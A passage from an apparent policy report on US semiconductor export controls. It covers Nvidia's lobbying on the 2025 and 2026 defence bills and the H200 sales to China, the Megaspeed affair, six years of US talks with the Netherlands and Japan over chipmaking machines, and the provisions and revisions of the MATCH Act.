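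On 9 October 2025 the Senate passed its defence bill, which included the act. On 3 December Huang came to Washington to see Trump and leading members of Congress. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that later that day he called the decision to leave the act out "wise". The White House had already lobbied against the act, so Huang's visit probably did not cause the decision, though the months of lobbying before the visit may have.

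Procedure may also help explain why the provision was dropped. Howell points out that the House had passed no matching provision, and Neuffer complains that the Senate had added its version without the usual committee review. When negotiators merge two bills, they can easily drop something that only one chamber has passed and the White House opposes. Still, the defence bill often carries such provisions, and two of the country's largest companies wanted this one. The companies on the losing side were richer and more experienced in Washington than the chip association, but they lacked the president's support.

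### The H200 and the conditions for selling it

Days after the GAIN AI Act failed, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent fee. The announcement followed months of lobbying by Huang, who had built a close relationship with the president, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The decision was Nvidia's biggest success on China, because the H200 was far better than the H20 or any Chinese chip.

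Nvidia had also asked to sell its newer Blackwell chips, and Trump had at one point seemed open to a weakened version, but he kept Blackwell off the list because senior cabinet members opposed it. Besides Nvidia's lobbying, the government had financial and diplomatic reasons to approve sales. The fee could bring in as much as $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia later reported for a single quarter. The decision also came about six weeks after the truce with Beijing, and Trump said he had told President Xi about it.

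The best evidence that companies helped shape the details is Teter's closed-door testimony to House members on 2 December 2026. According to a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia then asked Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, for their views, and the Chinese companies supplied edits. Kessler asked Teter to join a call with several agencies and present the Chinese companies' position. The Straits Times' report on the summary, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, says it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes.

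There is an innocent reason to ask buyers about licence terms. If Alibaba, for example, would refuse to disclose its remote users, a licence requiring disclosure would produce no sales, and officials would want to know that before settling the terms. But the conditions were meant to reassure people who feared that the buyers would help the Chinese military. Letting the seller pass the buyers' edits to the agencies gave both sides of the sale a private chance to weaken the safeguards, while BIS was not taking public comments on the H200 rule. The summary comes from one side of the dispute, because the committee's chair, Brian Mast, sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act. A full transcript would be better evidence.

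### Nearly 900,000 approved chips

Licensing records that Mast released in November 2026 show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. About a quarter were for Tencent (150,000) and Alibaba (75,000), which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. According to Lau and colleagues, a *New York Times* investigation found that some of the other approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

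A former Commerce official told CBS News that no licensing officer "in their right mind" would have approved chips for the buyers with clear military links. If career staff recommended refusal and political appointees overruled them after calls from Nvidia, that would be strong evidence of influence. But Trump had already announced that approved customers could buy the H200, so officials may simply have carried out his policy. The large Chinese internet companies were the obvious customers, so allowing H200 sales to China in any quantity more or less meant allowing sales to them.

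None of the approved chips had shipped by May, mainly because Beijing held up imports. Nvidia's lobbying had changed, or helped to change, the American rule several months before it brought in much revenue, so the lobbying would have looked like a failure that spring if judged by sales.

### The campaign against the 2026 bills

In late September 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked the Trump administration to press Congress to drop chip restrictions from the new defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed by Asianet Newsable. They mainly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act and also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. They repeated their warning about China's own chip industry and said some provisions would be hard to carry out.

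The companies were using the method that had worked in 2025, and they still had the access it required. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had sat at the head table at the White House dinner for Xi the week before, and Huang was about to meet Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. But this time the companies reportedly wanted changes to the bills rather than a broader retreat from controls on China, which suggests that they already expected some legislation to pass.

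They also faced better-funded opposition. Anthropic outspent Nvidia on lobbying in the second quarter, $1.97 million to $1.25 million, and spent $2.11 million in the third, almost as much as Nvidia. Infobae notes that Anthropic listed the AI OVERWATCH Act among its third-quarter lobbying subjects. The spending comparison is rough because Anthropic uses the lobbying law's definition of lobbying while Nvidia uses a tax-law definition, and because Anthropic's total covers many issues besides chips. Even so, Nvidia no longer had a clear spending advantage.

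### The Megaspeed affair

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Jensen Huang. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, and American authorities had been investigating it since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling some of them to China. Jensen Huang has admitted an affair with her but denies passing on confidential information. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Chinese government denies that Alice Huang is a spy.

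The main allegation about export policy concerns enforcement. The *Times* reported that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Warren described investigators as "reportedly muzzled". According to the House summary of Teter's testimony, Kessler allowed Teter to speak to enforcement officials about the open case, and they told him it would be "highly unusual" to give him information. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

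These facts support more than one reading. The Justice Department prosecutes export crimes, so sending it a case can mean the case is getting more serious. The officials who turned Teter away also seem to have resisted pressure. But it is hard to see why the head of BIS would let a supplier's lawyer discuss an open investigation into one of that supplier's largest customers. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, weeks after the scandal broke. An earlier listing could have warned the investigators' targets, or stopped more chips from reaching them.

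Nvidia's own precautions also came into question. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, Huang told senators that Teter had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, whereas Reuters' account of Teter's testimony dates the decision to October. Teter said that he may not have told Nvidia's customers in South-East Asia about it, so some of them may have kept selling equipment containing Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer that it thought was diverting them to China, a claim that could be true even if Nvidia asked too few questions.

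Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to take him back. He told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had called him twice during his absence (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Trump's personal help did not protect Nvidia's position in Congress, where Mast accused Huang of "willful blindness" to security after the House interview (KIOS).

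### The defence bill on 4 December 2026

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last consent needed to attach the three chip bills, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little in the final negotiations, though toolmakers won a concession on servicing machines. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had backed chip restrictions in the bill.

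Both chambers still had to pass the package containing the bills, and Trump had to sign it. A president cannot veto one provision without vetoing the whole package. The bills could still fail, as the GAIN AI Act had after coming close, but they had survived the stage where that act failed, when the White House usually asks for final changes.

### Why 2026 went differently

The two defence bills are useful to compare because the main companies, the president and the procedure were the same, though several other things had changed.

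| | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's position | White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act | Trump opposed Blackwell sales to China, as the AI OVERWATCH Act does |
| Relations with China | Trade truce five weeks old | Truce a year old; Xi had visited Washington in September |
| Industry | Microsoft and Amazon for the bill, Nvidia against | Anthropic for tighter controls, Nvidia and AMD against |
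| House | No matching provision | Committee had approved a version in January |
| Scandal | Smuggling reports, but no Megaspeed scandal | Megaspeed, Huang's resignation and two hearings |
| Next Congress | A year away | Democrats about to control both chambers |

Division within the industry does the least to explain when chipmakers' lobbying succeeded or failed. Nvidia won in 2025 even though larger companies disagreed with it, so disagreement alone was not enough to defeat it. Anthropic's opposition to Nvidia may have made it easier to defend the 2026 bills as acceptable to AI companies, but Microsoft and Amazon had made the same defense possible a year earlier.

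The trade truce probably mattered more in 2025, when it was new and the president had reason to avoid upsetting Beijing. But it does not explain the change on its own, because Trump and Xi were still on good terms when the administration restricted remote access in November 2026.

The dates only partly support the scandal as an explanation. The House's lopsided vote on remote access and the AI OVERWATCH Act's entry into the Senate's defence bill both came months before the *Times* report, so Congress already wanted stricter rules. But a Senate majority had also passed the GAIN AI Act, which was then dropped in the final negotiations. The 2026 negotiations took place after the scandal, which made it politically risky for any leader to be seen doing Nvidia a favour. The scandal may therefore have protected an existing majority from the kind of private intervention that had defeated it before.

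The midterm elections, held at almost the same time, had a similar effect. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If Republican leaders had dropped the bills in December, the new majority could have revived them within weeks and blamed Republicans for the delay. Nvidia recognized the change and looked for lobbyists with Democratic ties before the hearings. A comparison of just two years cannot separate the effect of the election from that of the scandal.

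The president's position is the explanation that best fits the chipmakers' wins and losses. Huang's lobbying failed in April 2025, when the administration wanted to restrict the H20, and succeeded in July, when it wanted to reopen trade with China. He won permission to sell China the H200 but not Blackwell chips, because Trump would go no further. The White House fought a 2025 bill it disliked, but Trump had less reason to fight the 2026 bill, which bans chips he has repeatedly said China should not have and leaves him some discretion over the H200.

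Lobbying still mattered, because it partly shaped the president's views. Trump kept strict limits on Nvidia in the spring of 2025, then loosened them over the following months while Huang and Sacks pressed him to allow sales. Nobody can say how much of the change came from their arguments and how much from rare earths or the prospect of revenue. But the lobbying worked only on points that Trump had not already settled for himself, and it gave Nvidia little protection once Congress acted on its own.

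### Records that could settle the question

The H200 conditions offer the best chance to establish clearly whether companies changed the rules. Investigators could compare the draft that Commerce sent to Nvidia, the edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and the final licence terms. If wording from those edits appears in the final terms, the two companies changed the rules, and investigators could see whether the changes weakened a safeguard or only fixed a practical problem. If none of it appears, the episode involved carelessness but had little effect.

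The useful records for the 880,000 approved chips are the recommendations on each application from career officials and from the Defense, State and Energy departments, which also review licences. If political appointees reversed recommended refusals soon after a call from Teter, that would point to influence. If officials at every level recommended approval, that would suggest they were carrying out the president's policy. Lutnick's and Kessler's calendars and phone records would show when any calls took place. The law keeps licence applications largely confidential, so Congress would have to obtain most of these files itself.

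The GAIN AI Act is harder to assess because its fate depended on conversations among a few negotiators and White House staff, who may have written little down. Messages from the White House to those negotiators in November 2025 could at least show whether officials were passing on Nvidia's requests or had objections of their own. Messages from November 2026 would show whether the administration tried to help Nvidia again and failed, or did not try.

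Some of these records may become public soon. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents, and his committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not agree to testify on 17 December. House Democrats are already looking into whether Nvidia shares linked to Lutnick's family affected his decisions, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas without Republican votes.

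## What negotiation with the Netherlands and Japan achieved, 2019 to 2024

The United States can act alone on the AI chip rules that Nvidia and its opponents are fighting over, but it needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to control chipmaking machines. American officials pressed one or both governments for most of the period from 2018 to 2024. Both governments now restrict machines that they used to let their companies sell freely. But neither has fully matched American limits on servicing machines already in China or on selling to blacklisted Chinese companies, and Chinese factories bought many machines during the talks.

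### The EUV machine that ASML never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020) describes how Washington got the sale stopped. American officials first looked for a way to block it themselves. At the time they could claim authority over a foreign-made machine only if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, which for this machine meant more than $37.5 million. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American parts fell below that threshold.

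Washington therefore had to rely on persuasion. The two governments held at least four rounds of talks, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired on 30 June, and shortly after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew it. The failed audit suggests that Washington had no rule it could use to stop the sale, although Fortune (2024) wrote that American rules had stopped ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

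The Dutch needed no new rule either, because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. They had approved the sale a year earlier, which is strong evidence that American pressure changed the outcome. Some of that pressure may have worked by persuading the Dutch. Allen and Goldston cite an internal Dutch defence ministry memo from October 2020, which concluded that continued exports would make it more likely that a NATO country would face advanced weapons in the future. It also mentioned the American appeal.

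Reuters mentions commercial pressure on Rutte to let the sale go ahead but does not say who applied it. ASML lost sales of its best product in China, but it continued to ship older machines there and expected its Chinese sales to grow in 2020.

### October 2022: controls before an agreement

The Biden administration consulted allies before issuing the October 2022 rule but did not wait for them to join. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* gives two reasons. Chinese factories were buying machines as fast as they could, so each month of talks would have let them buy more. Washington also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to accept losses it had refused to accept itself.

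The rule named 11 types of advanced equipment for which no foreign substitute existed, so American companies were unlikely to lose those orders immediately. But foreign rivals might develop substitutes. A Japanese toolmaker that had never thought it worth spending billions to compete with Applied Materials might decide to do so if it could have the Chinese market to itself. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

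Washington also made it easier for allies to adopt similar controls. BIS stressed the role of advanced chips in Chinese nuclear weapons research, which CSIS thinks was aimed partly at the Dutch, because EU law lets a member state restrict exports on its own when the goods may help make such weapons. The Dutch eventually relied on a public security provision instead. In December 2022 the Commerce Department put SMEE, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS thinks this probably helped win over the Dutch and Japanese, whose companies would otherwise have given up sales while a Chinese competitor kept buying American parts.

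### The January 2023 understanding

Washington wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from replacing the American tools and from selling advanced lithography machines to China. The two governments agreed to both requests in late January 2023, according to CSIS's sources. Some officials preferred to call the deal an "understanding" because they still had details to settle. None of the three governments published it, probably to give China less reason to retaliate.

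Because of the secrecy, toolmakers also didn't know what the governments had agreed, and they spent weeks trying to find out. ASML said it believed the Dutch parliament would have to pass new laws, but none were needed. The companies may have lobbied their governments beforehand, but they don't seem to have been closely involved in the final talks.

Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate the following month what the understanding left out. Allen and Goldston quote his list:

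- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still support advanced chip production in China.
- Neither government would restrict sales to particular Chinese companies.
- Neither would add controls aimed at China's own production of chipmaking equipment.

Dutch and Japanese law explains part of this. Both countries can add a machine to a control list fairly easily, but they restrict services only in connection with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses. The Netherlands has no list of restricted buyers outside its sanctions law, and Japan's list covers only buyers linked to such weapons or certain military uses.

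### The Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023

Japan's licence requirement for 23 kinds of equipment took effect in July 2023. The Dutch rule followed on 1 September and covered ASML's immersion DUV machines from the NXT:2000i upwards. BIS reviews American applications for such equipment with a presumption of denial, but Allen and Goldston cite a Reuters report that Japan would not apply that presumption. A Chinese factory might therefore have had a better chance of getting equipment licensed by Japan than by the United States, even where the two countries' lists matched.

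The Dutch published their rule two months before it took effect, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). This notice gave Chinese customers time to buy. ASML already held licences that let it keep shipping some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023, almost 15 months after the American rule. According to a *Financial Times* analysis that Allen and Goldston cite, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

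Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports* summarises a Bloomberg report that American officials asked ASML to cancel some shipments weeks before the cut-off, and that the company did so. The Dutch government also withdrew part of a licence for two advanced models. ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the withdrawal affected only a small number of Chinese customers.

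### The American claim over older ASML machines

The Dutch rule left out two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i. SMIC and other Chinese companies were already making advanced chips on machines of this kind. In October 2023 BIS claimed the right to license some sales of these machines itself because they contained American parts. It had dropped the 25 per cent threshold for American content in this equipment, so any amount was enough. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the change as a way to force the Netherlands to align.

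Sterling reports in *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* that ASML struggled to keep up with separate Dutch and American licensing systems. The company nevertheless said it would comply.

The two governments settled the matter in September 2024. The Commerce Department updated its rules on 5 September, and the Dutch announced their own licence requirement for both models the next day. ASML now applies to the Dutch government for these export licences instead of the US government. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company welcomed a more harmonised approach and called the move "a technical change".

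The Dutch requirement is formally broader because it applies to every destination outside the EU, whereas ASML had understood the American claim to cover only a limited number of advanced factories. But the Government of the Netherlands stresses in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that the requirement is not an export ban. ASML expected no effect on its finances, so it probably did not expect to lose many more sales. Washington gained a Dutch control that might outlast its own, and in return gave up the final decision on individual sales.

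### The dispute over servicing

A ban on selling new machines does little to restrict the use of those already installed. In spring 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took effect, Fortune reports. Rhodium Group calls this a core American aim in the talks. Washington hoped that, without foreign help maintaining complex tools, Chinese factories would get so few usable chips from each wafer that advanced production would slow sharply.

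Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, visited both countries to try to extend the 2023 agreement, according to Silicon UK's *US To Exempt Allies From Expanded China Chip Equipment Export Rules*. Chinese officials repeatedly warned Japan of severe economic retaliation if it further restricted sales or servicing, as Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024) reported for Bloomberg.

The talks seem to have had some effect in the Netherlands, where the government allegedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service its machines in China and supply spare parts. Allen and Goldston mention this but do not say which machines were covered. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP still found that no ally had matched US restrictions on supplying all tools and services to blacklisted companies.

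### The December 2024 exemptions

The expanded foreign direct product rule of 2 December 2024 could reach nearly all foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. To be exempt from the rule on advanced tools, an exporting country must have the item on its own control list and apply the same licence policy, a condition quoted in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. A government could therefore tighten its own rules to avoid the risk of losing control of its licensing.

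The exemption depends on where a machine ships from. ASML can export from the Netherlands under Dutch rules, but it would need an American licence to ship a covered machine from Singapore. This closed off a known way around national controls, which was to move production abroad. When Japan began to require licences for certain chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank study that Allen and Goldston cite. ASML had also threatened early in 2024 to move out of the Netherlands, and CSIS points out that it now had less reason to, because American controls would apply if it left.

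South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel got no exemption. In July, Reuters' sources had expected South Korea to receive one, according to RTÉ's *New US rule on foreign chip equipment exports to China*. Germany got one even though it had resisted matching the American controls, but Rhodium Group warned that BIS could withdraw it.

Toolmakers also got some of what they wanted. They had asked for a list of names to check their customers against, and BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List. BIS also created a licence exception for some factories that make older chips.

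The exemptions largely preserved the gap between American and allied restrictions on sales to blacklisted buyers. BIS applied a much longer list of restricted tools to 16 organisations close to Huawei and SMIC. Tokyo Electron could still ship them an ordinary etching machine from Japan without an American licence if Japan did not control it, but needed a licence to ship the same machine from Malaysia. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted Chinese companies fell only slightly in early 2025, according to partial figures from the House committee.

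Rhodium Group expected the Dutch and Japanese to quietly tighten their own rules afterwards. The Dutch announced controls on measuring and inspection equipment within six weeks, though the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) says these covered "only a very limited number of technologies and goods".

### Results of the seven episodes

| Episode | American pressure or inducement | What allies did | Main gap |
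|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machine, 2019 | Ministerial lobbying, intelligence report | The Dutch let the licence lapse | All DUV machines |
| US controls, October 2022 | Washington accepts losses first | Nothing yet | Dutch and Japanese tools |
| Understanding, January 2023 | US example, listing of SMEE | Both promised to control advanced tools | Servicing, listed buyers, parts for Chinese toolmakers |
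| National rules, 2023 | Follow-up to the understanding | Japan controlled 23 kinds of tool, the Dutch newer immersion machines | Months of legal sales, softer licence policy |
| Older ASML models, October 2023 | US claim based on American parts | ASML complied | Most Chinese factories |
| Dutch takeover, September 2024 | US claim gives way to Dutch licensing | The Dutch required licences for both models | No general ban |
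| Expanded FDPR, December 2024 | Exemptions that BIS can withdraw | The Dutch added some tools in 2025 | Servicing, listed buyers |

### Did the talks make allied rules stricter?

US negotiation almost certainly influenced Dutch and Japanese export controls. The Dutch approved an EUV sale in 2018, before Washington intervened, and neither country had previously required licences for most of the tools it controlled in 2023. Dick Schoof, then the Dutch prime minister, said in January 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). The two governments might have adopted some controls anyway as their own worries about China grew, but probably later and on fewer machines.

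Chinese customs data suggest that the rules had some effect. Rhodium Group found that the average price of a lithography system imported to China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024, while the worldwide average for ASML's non-EUV machines rose by about 20 per cent. If like-for-like prices in China also rose by 20 per cent, the remaining increase of at least two and a half times (3 ÷ 1.2) would mean that Chinese factories had switched to much better machines. The trend peaked in the second half of 2023 and then levelled off, about when the Dutch restrictions began to take effect. Factories that had just stocked up would also have bought less, so the rules may not fully explain the change.

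### Did they delay or weaken American rules?

The evidence of delay is strongest for 2024. In July, Reuters' sources expected the new American rule in August. By mid-September, Washington and Tokyo were close to a deal and the White House hoped to publish the rule before the November election, according to TrendForce's *US and Japan on the Verge of Deal to Restrict Chip Technology* (2024), which summarises the *Financial Times*. BIS issued the rule in December.

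China imported almost $26 billion of chipmaking equipment in the first seven months of that year, a record, according to Capital Brief, citing Bloomberg. At that pace, about $3.7 billion a month, a four-month delay could have let in roughly $15 billion more. The delay's actual effect was smaller because the new rule still allowed many of those machines.

The wait also delayed limits on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, because BIS had put them in the same package. News of those limits leaked in late July, and CSIS reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling on a massive scale by early August. BIS didn't issue the limits until December, and it gave suppliers another month before they took effect.

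The talks with allies probably caused part of this delay, but no published record shows how much. BIS was also drafting an extremely complicated rule, and American companies were lobbying over it. The previous big update had come 14 months earlier, and according to CSIS, Washington and its allies had managed at most about one a year.

Moving first does not prevent stockpiling either. After October 2022, Chinese factories could no longer buy the 11 restricted types of American tool, but they had between nine and 15 months to stock up on Dutch and Japanese ones. In 2024 they could keep buying from everyone. Moving first therefore helps most when only American companies can supply the tools, and much less when a Japanese company can supply them too.

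Allies may also have narrowed the 2024 rule. BIS left CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM memory chips, off the Entity List even though the company was trying to make high-bandwidth memory. CSIS cites an unconfirmed report from the trade publication DigiTimes that Japan had argued forcefully against listing CXMT. CSIS gives more weight to commercial interests, since CXMT was expanding fast and toolmakers found its orders too attractive to turn down. American companies had the same interest in those orders as Japanese ones, so the omission is weak evidence that Japan persuaded BIS.

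The exemptions are much better evidence that the wish for agreement weakened the controls. BIS had written a rule that could reach almost any machine from ASML or Tokyo Electron, but exempted those the companies ship from their home countries. As Rhodium Group notes, Washington could have left out the exemptions and relied on its own authority. The rule was therefore weaker than it could have been, though still stricter than any earlier controls.

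It is harder to know whether that harsher version would have worked. ASML obeyed the October 2023 claim, which the Dutch government had not endorsed. But that claim covered only a few factories, and the Dutch government soon replaced it. A claim over much of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's business in China would have given the Dutch and Japanese governments far more reason to resist.

### When allies tightened their rules

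Several of the seven episodes are steps in the same negotiation, so together they amount to only about three rounds of bargaining. The first, in 2018 and 2019, concerned one machine. The second ran from October 2022 to the national rules of 2023, and the third from October 2023 to December 2024. The Netherlands took part in all three rounds and Japan in only the last two. Three rounds are too few to separate the effects of conditions that often occurred together.

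The small number of suppliers helped. Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99 per cent of the world's main lithography machines in 2019, so Washington had to persuade only two governments to cut off the supply. But this was true in every round of negotiations, so it can't explain why some requests succeeded and others failed.

A shared view of the threat is a more informative explanation, though it is hard to separate from American persuasion. In 2023 the Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security, but Washington had been sharing its own intelligence with the Dutch since at least 2019. Agreement about EUV machines also did not extend to every older machine.

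Acting first may have made American requests easier for allies to accept, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. The United States acted first in the second round of negotiations and got results, but in 2019 it had got what it wanted without first restricting comparable American tools. It also acted first on servicing and blacklisted buyers, and allies mostly did not follow.

The same is true of US claims of jurisdiction over foreign-made goods. Washington had no usable claim in 2019, and the Dutch still withheld the machine. The October 2023 claim seems to have worked, since the Dutch adopted a matching control within 11 months. But such claims don't reliably lead to matching controls. The December 2024 rule covered South Korean toolmakers, yet Allen and Goldston found no equivalent South Korean controls the following March. CSIS had suggested that Seoul might be comfortable with US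 control, since China would have less reason to punish it for a rule Washington had imposed. A threat to take over licensing works best on a government that wants to make its own licensing decisions, and some governments may prefer to let Washington take the blame.

The content of Washington's requests seems to have mattered at least as much as how it made them. The Dutch and Japanese agreed most readily to control particular machines, which their laws already let them do, and resisted broad limits on services and named buyers, for which they had much weaker legal powers. Still, they had two years after the 2023 understanding to seek new powers, and their toolmakers were earning billions from sales those powers would have restricted.

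## The MATCH Act and the threat to act without allies

After six years of talks, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and could still sell to many companies that the United States had blacklisted. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would set a deadline for the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop both. If either government missed it, the US Commerce Department would have to restrict that country's machines itself. The bill is one of the three that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach to the NDAA.

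### From signature to American control

Members of both parties introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. In that first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the clock starts when the president signs:

1. Talks with allied governments begin at once, and by day 90 officials brief Congress on progress and on incentives that might help.
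2. By day 60, the head of BIS and the Secretary of State, working with the Energy and Defense departments, list the machines and factories to be covered.
3. By day 150, they certify that every supplier country has matched the American controls, or name those that have not.
4. They may extend this deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the delay serves national security despite the risk of stockpiling.
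5. Without the certificate, they must claim authority over machines from the countries they named and restrict them directly.

A single holdout prevents the certificate, but the limits on sales then apply only to that country. If Japan matched the controls and the Netherlands did not, Japan would license Tokyo Electron's sales and the United States would license ASML's. The servicing rule is not restricted to the holdout, so a Dutch refusal could also bring Japanese engineers under American licensing until officials lifted the requirement for Japan.

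The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), along with a claim over any machine that has more than zero controlled American content. Like the December 2024 rule, the bill also reaches machines that contain chips made with American technology. Officials can work through components instead. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California, for example, and Washington could let them go to the Netherlands only if the finished machines stay out of China. A company that defied the controls could face fines, seizure of assets or the loss of American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

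An ally can later end the American controls by adopting its own. If it then weakens its controls, US officials must reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The act expires after five years.

### Which machines and factories the bill covers

The bill combines a country-wide control on certain machines with a factory control, which keeps almost everything away from certain buyers.

The country-wide control covers "chokepoint" machines, which China does not yet make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This test partly answers the worry that broad controls hand Chinese toolmakers a market, because it tends to leave out tools that China already makes well. But the first version also named some machines regardless of the test:

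- all immersion DUV lithography machines;
- cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes in chilled wafers and are useful for memory chips;
- tools for making the vertical connections in stacked chips;
- tools that deposit cobalt.

The factory control covered any plant in China that makes advanced chips, and any plant ever owned or controlled by SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker. It also extended to their business partners, so a European company's factory in China could have lost its supplies because the company had a joint research agreement with Hua Hong. Existing foreign-owned factories, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt from the country-wide control, which would ease some of South Korea's concerns.

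Servicing covers repairs, calibration, software updates, training and advice, in person or remotely. Under the first version of the bill, officials would have refused all licences for servicing at covered factories. Its definition of a country-wide control also included servicing, so even a Chinese plant making only car chips would have lost maintenance on its immersion machines.

### What changed between April and December

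Representative Michael Baumgartner, the bill's Republican sponsor, rewrote it within three weeks. The new text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), no longer names cryogenic etching tools, Huawei or Hua Hong. It covers factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC only if they were already under US restrictions on 1 January 2026, and it drops the clause on business partners. It still covers immersion machines, through an entry on the American control list with one of its technical conditions removed.

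The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the rewritten bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, after adding a further amendment from Baumgartner, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Only two of the other 21 bills the committee approved that day drew more opposition.

The Senate bill kept the original deadline and the refusal to license servicing, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. It would make Commerce act only once diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would materially harm national security. According to ChinaTalk, the bill also puts more weight on positive incentives for allies.

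| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, April | House substitute, 20 April | Defence bill, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for talks | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | Eight months, according to press reports |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | Text not yet public |
| Servicing | Licence, always refused | Licence, always refused | Licence, no set policy | Licence, no outright ban |

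The first version gave allies 150 days, plus a 90-day extension if they were making progress. The House substitute gives every ally the full 240 days without conditions.

Press accounts of the servicing rules disagree because they describe different versions of the bill. IO+ wrote in October that the bill would end servicing of installed machines, which matches the April House bill and the Senate bill. Tom's Hardware combined two versions. It reported that lawmakers had dropped the cryogenic tools, but it still listed Huawei, Hua Hong and a presumption of denial for servicing. Eastland reported in December that lawmakers had softened a servicing ban into a licence requirement, but the House text had contained that change for more than seven months, so it was new only compared with the Senate bill.

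Licences for servicing may also be of limited use. The House substitute's definition of servicing includes repair but does not mention supplying parts, and parts for a covered factory would face a prohibition or a presumption of denial. Under a literal reading, a Dutch engineer could get a licence to replace a laser even if nobody had a licence to ship the new one. BIS could close this gap when it writes the rules, or use it to keep the ban in practice.

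### Who wanted the changes

In a Reuters report on the bill's rewrite, Karen Freifeld wrote that the first version had alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad. One expert told her the bill had become a "runaway train" because it added new restrictions as well as making allies match existing ones.

Freifeld does not name a company behind any of the changes, but the beneficiaries are clear for cryogenic etching, where Lam competes with Tokyo Electron. The House substitute also added two clauses that suit American toolmakers. Under one, nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. The other bars officials from using the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies.

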